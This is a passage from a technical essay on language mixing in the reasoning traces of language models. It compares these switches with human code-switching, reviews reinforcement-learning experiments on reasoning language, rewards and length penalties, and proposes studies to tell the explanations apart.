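People and models switch languages most similarly when they use technical terms. Many of the forum writers' English words concerned renting, such as "lease" and "utility", and most of these students had probably never rented a home before they moved to the United States. They used the language in which they had learned about renting. Similarly, a model trained on more English than Chinese text about polynomial division could be more likely to produce the English term. It could also have learned the English term from Chinese pages that already contained it.

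The Gaokao problems complicate the first explanation, because QwQ-32B-Preview switched to English on them although it did better using only Chinese. A person who reasons in the language they learned a subject in would have stayed in Chinese. So even if the model's habit started with material it learned in English, it extends beyond that material.

The model partly follows the grammatical limits on how people switch languages. In 因为除法会undefined ("because the division becomes undefined"), it omits the "be" that English would need before "undefined". Chinese needs no such verb, so the omission is correct if Chinese is the matrix language. "相似 triangles" ("similar triangles") also satisfies Poplack's rule on word order, because both languages put the adjective first.

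But elsewhere in the polar-coordinate trace, the model gives a range of angles in Chinese and adds "which π/2 satisfies" in English. Chinese puts a relative clause before the word it describes, so the two languages' word orders differ at that point. A model could have learned these limits from mixed-language text, or it could follow them because it learned each language's grammar separately. One trace can't show how often the model breaks them.

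Mathematical notation may act like Clyne's trigger words, since formulas and variable names are the same in Chinese and English. In the polar-coordinate trace, English appears directly beside formulas, as in "θ is π/2 radians". But formulas are common throughout such a trace, so the proximity could be coincidental. A fair test would compare the distance to the nearest formula at switch points with the distance at similar points without a switch.

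English words can also lead to more English. The model first writes 正x轴 for the positive x-axis. After two more sentences containing "positive y-axis", it writes "positive x-axis" instead.

Unpredictable words could cause switches in a model for reasons unrelated to mental effort. Suppose a model can complete a Chinese sentence with one of three Chinese tokens, with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 20%, or with an English token at 30%. Greedy decoding, which Li and colleagues used, picks the English token even though the Chinese ones together have 70% of the probability. Switches would then cluster where Chinese has several competing wordings. On this account, entropy should predict switching in models, although Calvillo and colleagues found no such effect in people.

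Stock phrases add the least to the reasoning. In one trace, the model gives its final answer in Chinese and then adds the heading "Final Answer" in English. The heading probably comes from English worked solutions that use it. The model can't have switched to English for precision, because the Chinese sentence had already introduced the answer.

Reinforcement learning could then have spread the phrase "Final Answer" by accident. A trace that hits the token limit usually gets no reward and never reaches its "Final Answer", so the phrase is correlated with success without causing it. "Wait" could spread the same way if it tends to introduce useful checks. But a Chinese heading or a Chinese word for "wait" would get the same benefit, so accidental reinforcement is a better explanation for the spread of these phrases than for their being in English.

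Switching languages fully when stuck looks the most strategic, and students in language classrooms similarly return to their first language to sort out a difficulty. But this kind of switch may be less distinct from a one-word switch than it seems, because the same word can begin either. Both of Li and colleagues' examples of a full switch begin with 或者 followed by "perhaps" or "maybe". In one of their stock formulas, "maybe我需要找到一个多项式" ("maybe I need to find a polynomial"), only "maybe" is in English.

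A model that is stuck writes more hedges. If it usually hedges in English, it will write more English words, and each one makes another more likely. Difficulty would then lead to full switches even if English didn't help the model. This would fit the finding that the model often still fails after it changes language. Replacing "maybe" with its Chinese equivalent at these points would test whether the model switches to English anyway.

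### No listener and nothing to pronounce

Some of the reasons people switch languages cannot apply directly to a reasoning trace. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel speculate that people switch partly to warn readers that something difficult is coming, but a model reasoning toward a checkable answer has no reader to warn. It could still switch before difficult material if it learned the pattern from text that people wrote for readers.

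Li and colleagues offer a social explanation for one switch in their experiment, in which a probe replaced the Chinese word 优雅 with "elegant" in a sentence about finding a more elegant method. They suggest that calling a solution elegant can sound immodest in Chinese. However, neither the model nor the probe had an audience that might find the word immodest. The model was about to use the Chinese word, and the researchers had trained the probe to predict which switches lead to correct answers.

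People also have to say or type their words. Bilingual speakers slow down before a switch, and forum writers were more likely to switch at Chinese words that take more keystrokes. A model produces each token in one step, regardless of its length. A word's length could affect where the model switches only through patterns in the training text, or because longer words sometimes take more tokens.

Ease of production also means something different for a model. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel reject it as a complete explanation of why people switch languages, but under greedy decoding the explanation is true of models by definition, because a model writes an English token only when that token is the most probable one. It doesn't explain why the token was probable, which the proposed causes are meant to do.

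People hold back one of their languages mainly because of who is listening. A reasoning trace also has no listener, and a reward based only on the final answer doesn't replace that constraint.

The closest human equivalent of a reasoning trace may be the notes a bilingual person makes while working alone. Forum posts and conversations are meant for other people, so some of the differences between human and model switching could come from comparing communication with private work.

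### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have fitted the same statistical model of switch points to human text and reasoning traces. Calvillo and colleagues' method could be adapted to do this. Researchers would translate the English parts of QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese traces into Chinese, pair each switch with a similar point where the model stayed in Chinese, and fit one regression to the traces and the human text together. They would then test whether each predictor has the same effect in people and in the model.

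Li and colleagues' existing experiment could supply enough traces. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 7.22 switches per problem on 500 problems, or about 3,600 in total, and roughly half of those would have been into English. For comparison, Calvillo and colleagues had 1,476 pairs. Suitable human text would be harder to find, because people may switch for different reasons when discussing apartments than when solving equations. Bilingual students' written solutions to mathematics problems would be a better match, preferably including some they wrote only for themselves.

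The regression should include a word's length in letters and its length in tokens as separate predictors. If length in letters still predicted the model's switches after controlling for tokens, the model probably copied the pattern from people, who have to type or pronounce the word. If only length in tokens predicted them, that would favor the shorter-encoding explanation. Entropy, the distance to the last formula and the language of the last hedge would test the other explanations. Researchers could read surprisal and entropy from the model's own probabilities, but would have to estimate them for people with a separate language model.

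Running the same analysis on the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B would help separate copying from the effects of later training. That model switched 1.98 times per Chinese problem, so the analysis would have about 500 switches into English to work with. If it switched at the same kinds of words as QwQ-32B-Preview, later training would mainly have made an existing pattern more frequent. If the stock formulas and full changes of language appeared only in QwQ-32B-Preview, they would have to come from its example traces or reinforcement learning.

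## Predictions that tell the explanations apart

Much of the evidence for one explanation of language mixing also fits several others. To choose between them, researchers need results that some explanations predict and others rule out.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause. Explanations with the same letter in a column make the same prediction, so that column's result can't tell them apart. The pretraining row uses the version of that explanation in which a model reasons best in its dominant languages.

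| Explanation | Language that arrives | When mixing rises | Harder problems | Length penalty | Consistency reward | Repeated runs | Translating the foreign words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages of the pretraining text | Best represented (A) | Pretraining, then RLVR (A, B) | More mixing (A) | No change (A) | Less mixing, lower accuracy (B) | Same language (A) | Lower accuracy (B) |
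| Internal working language | Pivot language (A) | Pretraining (A) | No clear prediction | No change (A) | Less mixing, same accuracy (A) | Same language (A) | Same accuracy (A) |
| Shorter encodings | Fewest tokens (A) | RLVR (B) | More mixing near the cap (A) | More mixing | Less mixing, longer traces | Same language (A) | Same accuracy, unless the trace hits the cap (A) |
| Rewards that ignore readability | No prediction | RLVR (B) | No clear prediction | No change (A) | Less mixing, same accuracy (A) | Can differ (B) | Same accuracy (A) |
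| Switches that help reach the answer | Solves the most problems (A) | RLVR (B) | More mixing (A) | No change (A) | Less mixing, lower accuracy (B) | Same language (A) | Lower accuracy (B) |
| Tokens reinforced by accident | Already common in traces (A) | RLVR (B) | Larger chance swings | No change (A) | Less mixing, same accuracy (A) | Can differ (B) | Same accuracy (A) |
| Bilingual training examples | Languages of the examples (A) | Fine-tuning | No clear prediction | No change (A) | Less mixing, same accuracy (A) | Same language (A) | Same accuracy (A) |

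The letters for the arriving language describe a typical model. English usually has the largest share of the pretraining text, serves as the pivot, takes the fewest tokens, gives the most correct answers and is already common in traces and examples. Six explanations therefore predict a switch to English, and seeing one supports all six. Thai and Ukrainian, where Qwen and Llama drifted in opposite ways, are more informative because no single language may have all of these properties there.

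The explanations predict the same effect of a language-consistency reward on mixing and differ only in the side effects they predict. Only the encoding account predicts that a length penalty would increase mixing. To test this, researchers would have to count language switches per token, because the penalty also shortens reasoning traces.

The pretraining and usefulness rows differ only in timing. Both explanations may be true, with the pretraining text making English useful. Timing is hard to establish in models that start from distilled traces, because those traces may already mix languages. Repeated runs are rare, and even the late Tina checkpoints come from a single run.

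### Rewarding English or the prompt's language

Dobler and colleagues at Apple trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters. These were three pretrained Qwen3 models, the same three sizes after further training by Alibaba, two Gemma 3 models and SmolLM3. Each run used prompts in one of 11 languages (English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Thai, Bengali, Telugu or Swahili) or in all 11 together. Software generated problems for 62 kinds of task and made a task harder once the model solved more than 70% of recent attempts.

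A correct answer earned 1 point. Only correct answers could earn another 0.5 for format and 0.5 for reasoning in the rewarded language, which was English in some runs and the prompt's language in others. A correct, well-formatted response therefore earned 2 points if its reasoning was in the rewarded language and 1.5 otherwise. When the reward favored the prompt's language, reasoning in English would earn more on average only if its success rate were more than a third higher, for example over 80% instead of 60%.

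Both rewards worked well on the languages used in training. With the reward for the prompt's language, 94.9% of traces were in that language, and with the English reward, 90.7% were in English. The training also affected reasoning on prompts in other languages. When models trained to reason in a single prompt language were given questions in a new language, 51.0% of their traces were in the training language, 35.0% in the new language and 9.0% in English.

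English reasoning had an average advantage of 2.8 percentage points on training languages, with a range of 1.3 to 4.1 across the five models that allowed a comparison. This average excludes eight of the 50 pairs of runs, in which one model did not adopt the rewarded language. Including them lowers it to 2.4 points. Some gaps were much larger, such as on easy mathematics, where the smaller Gemma model scored more than 10 points higher with English reasoning in several languages.

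The language of the training prompts had a separate effect. Training in one language usually improved performance in others, but the three Qwen3 models that had been through Alibaba's later training lost 12 to 16 points on hard mathematics in their training language. These losses occurred under the English reward, so reasoning in a weaker language was not the cause. Training on English prompts prevented most of the loss.

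The study's design shows why it matters how often a model initially reasons in the prompt's language. Dobler and colleagues used the reward for reasoning in that language only if at least 2.5% of the model's initial traces were in it. At 2.5%, a group of eight traces has an 18% chance of containing at least one such trace, and a step of 512 traces contains about 13. At 0.1%, the chance per group is 0.8%, and about one such trace appears every two steps. But the threshold was a precaution, and the researchers did not test what happens below it.

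Using some English at the start was also not always enough for the English reward to make a model switch. With some training languages, Qwen3-4B-Base and the smaller Gemma model began with some English but kept reasoning in the prompt's language. In those cases, their accuracy stayed close to that of models rewarded for using the prompt's language. When the same models did switch to English, their accuracy consistently improved, which supports the view that reasoning in English helps them.

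An advantage of 2.8 points would start a drift slowly. With English in 1% of traces, the slope formula for a correctness reward gives 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.028, or about 0.0003, which is about a tenth of the slope for the 30-point gap in the Ukrainian example. But these gaps were measured between finished models, half of which had practiced reasoning in the prompt's language. They could have been wider early in training, when a drift would begin.

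Dobler and colleagues rewarded a particular language in every run, so their study can't show whether models would drift into another language without such a reward. A third set of runs with no language reward would have tested that directly. They also ran each combination only once, so the results can't show how much of a difference is due to chance.

### Experiments that varied more than one cause

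*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* compared Qwen3-8B with a version of it further pretrained on Japanese text, giving both the same reward for reasoning in Japanese. Within a few hundred steps, the further-pretrained version was writing all its traces in Japanese. The original Qwen3-8B used Japanese in 6 of 192 traces after 4,000 steps and the same number after 15,000, and only when the task asked for it.

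The paper concludes that Japanese pretraining and the language reward are both necessary. The comparison is strong evidence that a reward can't easily make up for missing Japanese pretraining. But the Japanese version had also been through other training, so its pretraining text may not be the only reason for the difference.

Qwen3-8B's rate of Japanese use, 3.1%, was above Dobler and colleagues' threshold but did not grow. A likely reason is that the Japanese traces were concentrated in a few tasks, so most groups contained none to reinforce.

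*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* varied both the starting examples and the reward, though not in every combination. Before any new training, Qwen3-4B reasoned in the prompt's language on more than 99% of attempts at Chinese and Russian problems, but on at most 0.1% of attempts in Spanish, French and Arabic. Russian needed the most tokens of these languages, 31% more than English, so shorter encodings can't explain which prompt languages the model reasoned in.

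Fine-tuning on translated traces raised average use of the prompt's language from 39.8% to 99.4%. It also left 21.1% of non-English traces unfinished, compared with 3.2% of English ones. Most of the unfinished non-English traces failed because the model got stuck in a loop, repeating itself. Reinforcement learning then almost eliminated unfinished traces, both in the run with a language reward and in the run that rewarded only correctness. In the correctness-only run, the model returned to English.

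English could have gained an early advantage in the first run because English traces finished more often. The researchers trained each version once, and the two runs also differed in token cap and batch size.

In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, the effect of RLVR also depended on which languages the model trained on together. Adding Korean problems did not stop Llama's collapse from Ukrainian into English. Adding Chinese and English as well raised the Ukrainian share of its traces to 79.6%, although accuracy was 7.4 points lower than with Ukrainian alone. This is surprising on a simple supply account, because English prompts should have made English more available. If each run had the same number of steps, the model may just have seen too few Ukrainian problems to collapse.

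Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, ran the closest available test of length penalties and repeated runs, though only in English. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model to turn descriptions of events into sentences. The model could choose between equally correct wordings, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and the longer "knew that the answer was wrong". They tried four levels of length penalty, with and without a KL penalty, and ran each combination with three random seeds.

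Without a length or KL penalty, the final share of shorter wordings ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the seed. When there was no KL penalty, adding any length penalty led to the shorter wording in all three seeds. With a KL penalty, the shift was more gradual. Chance can therefore determine the outcome of a neutral choice, and even a small penalty per token can make that outcome consistent. This has not been tested for a choice between languages.

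Clark and colleagues also derive how far a length penalty should move a model. If two correct responses differ by Δ tokens, the log-odds of the shorter one should rise by

λΔ/β

where λ is the penalty per token and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. This is the endpoint of training, which a short run may not reach. With a β of 0.04, saving one token raises the odds by 28% if λ is 0.01 and about twelvefold if λ is 0.1.

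By contrast, when one language leads to more correct answers, repeated training runs should favor the same language. That happened in the artificial English–Chinese example from *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97% on the training prompts, with a standard deviation of 2 points across three seeds.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) varied the starting examples and the mix of training problems. They taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the input, backward from the result, or both. Models that had seen both methods learned during GRPO to use each where it worked, and scored at least 95% in all three runs. Models that had seen only one leveled off at about 50% to 60% and developed no new method.

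If languages behave like these methods, useful switching should be selective, with a model leaving Chinese for English only where English helps. QwQ-32B-Preview switched to English on the Gaokao problems even though it did better on them in Chinese, which doesn't fit this prediction.

The table shows which of four proposed causes these experiments varied. "Fixed" includes causes that were absent from every run.

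| Experiment | Pretraining | Starting examples | Length penalty | Language reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobler and colleagues | Varied | Partly varied | Fixed | Varied, never absent |
| *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* | Varied | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* | Fixed | Varied before RLVR | Fixed | Varied |
| *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* | Varied | Fixed | Fixed | Varied |
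| Clark and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed | Varied | Fixed |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Fixed | Varied | Fixed | Fixed |

No published experiment seems to have crossed all four. Developers' recipes don't help much, because they tend to introduce several measures at once. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade*, for example, combined limits on trace length with a reward of −1 for any trace containing a foreign language.

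### Three thought experiments

Suppose researchers give a model a new tokenizer that needs 20% fewer tokens for Hindi than for English, then train the model on English problems. The encoding account predicts that Hindi will start to appear in the reasoning if the token limit is low enough to cut off many English traces. It predicts no change if the limit lets every trace finish and there is no length penalty.

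The pretraining, working-language and bilingual-example accounts predict no change under either cap, since the caps don't change the model's pretraining text, working language or examples. Accidental reinforcement and rewards that ignore readability also give Hindi no new advantage. The usefulness account predicts no change only if "useful" means that the model reasons better in Hindi. Otherwise, it can also predict more Hindi under a tight cap, because finishing helps the model reach the right answer.

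**Equal languages with different token costs.** Suppose a model's pretraining text is half in one language and half in another, with the same content in both. The model reasons equally well in either language, but a trace takes 1,000 tokens in the compact language and 1,300 in the other. With a length penalty, the encoding account predicts a move to the compact language. By Clark and colleagues' formula, a penalty of 0.001 per token and a β of 0.04 would multiply the odds of a trace in the compact language by about 1,800. The same penalty would raise the odds of borrowing a foreign word by only 2.5% if the word saves one token. A length penalty should therefore favor changing the language of the whole trace far more than scattering foreign words through it.

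Neither the pretraining account nor the usefulness account predicts a preference for one language here. The working-language account predicts no single pivot language, and the bilingual-example account predicts no preference if the examples are balanced too. Rewards that ignore readability would allow either language. The accidental-reinforcement account predicts that one language may take over, but not the same one in every run.

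Two languages that work equally well may not be equally common at the start of training, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* proves that a small lead can grow. Suppose the model uses language A in 50% of its traces and language B in 30%, and guesses without reasoning in the other 20%. Reasoning in either language succeeds 60% of the time and guessing succeeds 10% of the time, so the average success rate is 50%. In the paper's simplified model, the push toward each option is its share times the difference between its success rate and the average, which is 0.05 for A and 0.03 for B. A's lead over B therefore grows until the guessing disappears.

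Repeated reinforcement learning runs from one pretrained model could end up using the same language because they all inherit its small initial bias toward that language, not because the language is useful. Researchers would have to repeat the pretraining as well as the reinforcement learning to tell these explanations apart.

If a bilingual model is trained with random rewards, neither language receives a higher reward on average, so the usefulness, pretraining and encoding accounts predict no consistent change. The working-language and bilingual-example accounts predict that mixing will stay near its starting rate. Accidental reinforcement predicts that individual runs will drift in different directions, and clipping may push them toward the language that is already more common. Rewards that ignore readability would not prevent this drift.

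The English–Chinese model described above would be a convenient test. With random rewards, its use of Chinese should scatter around 42% instead of rising to 97%. By chance alone, ten runs would all move in the same direction only about 0.2% of the time.

### A study that could separate the causes

A decisive study would test every combination of settings for the four causes in the table. Researchers could pretrain small models from scratch, as Zhao and colleagues did in their work on solution formats. They would choose a tokenizer that needs fewer tokens for the minority language, so that the pretraining and encoding accounts predict switches in opposite directions.

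| Cause | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 90% in one language, 10% in the other | Half in each |
| Starting examples | Each in one language | The same solutions with some words switched |
| Length penalty | None | A small cost per token |
| Consistency reward | None | A reward for the share of words in the prompt's language |

This gives 16 combinations. With five separately pretrained models for each mix of languages, the study would need ten pretrained models and 80 reinforcement learning runs. Every run contributes to every comparison. If the final mixing rates of otherwise identical runs have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the 40 runs with a length penalty and the 40 without would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, compared with about 12.6 in a separate experiment with five runs on each side. The effect of the pretraining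 mix would be less certain, because the 80 runs start from only ten separately pretrained models.

If a length penalty moved traces toward the minority language, that would support the encoding account. If traces moved toward the majority language only in the models pretrained on unequal amounts of the two languages, that would support the pretraining account. Examples that switch languages should raise mixing before reinforcement learning begins, and later checkpoints would show whether the increase lasts. If the consistency reward lowered accuracy, switching was probably useful. Large differences between otherwise identical runs would point to accidental reinforcement.

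Varying the causes in combination also tests whether they depend on one another. If a lack of restraint is necessary for mixing, the other three causes should have large effects without the consistency reward and small ones with it. Changing one cause at a time would not reveal this. The design would not separate the effect of the pretraining text from that of an internal pivot the model learned from it, since both would change together.

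Two additions would cover the remaining predictions. Ten more runs with random rewards, one for each pretrained model, would show how much mixing changes when no language can be useful. The researchers could also test several checkpoints for accidental reinforcement, using the translation test proposed earlier.

The KL penalty would have to be the same in every run because it can hide an effect. Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty preserved some of the formats that otherwise disappeared. The study would also need to measure both single words and whole traces, because Wang, Liu and colleagues, and Ki and colleagues, found mixing in traces that passed a language check.

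Such a study could follow the example of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language (2026)*, which fixed the rewards, the set of runs and the rules for interpreting the results before the first training step. Each run took about 78 GPU-hours with responses of up to 1,536 tokens. At that rate, 80 runs would take about 6,200 GPU-hours, plus the compute for pretraining, and longer traces would take more.

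*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models (2026)* is a protocol for a smaller study that would test already trained models under different combinations of prompt language, requested reasoning language and token budget, with language mixing as one of the outcomes. It could show whether a tight budget changes how existing models mix languages, but not whether training under a tight budget causes models to start mixing them.
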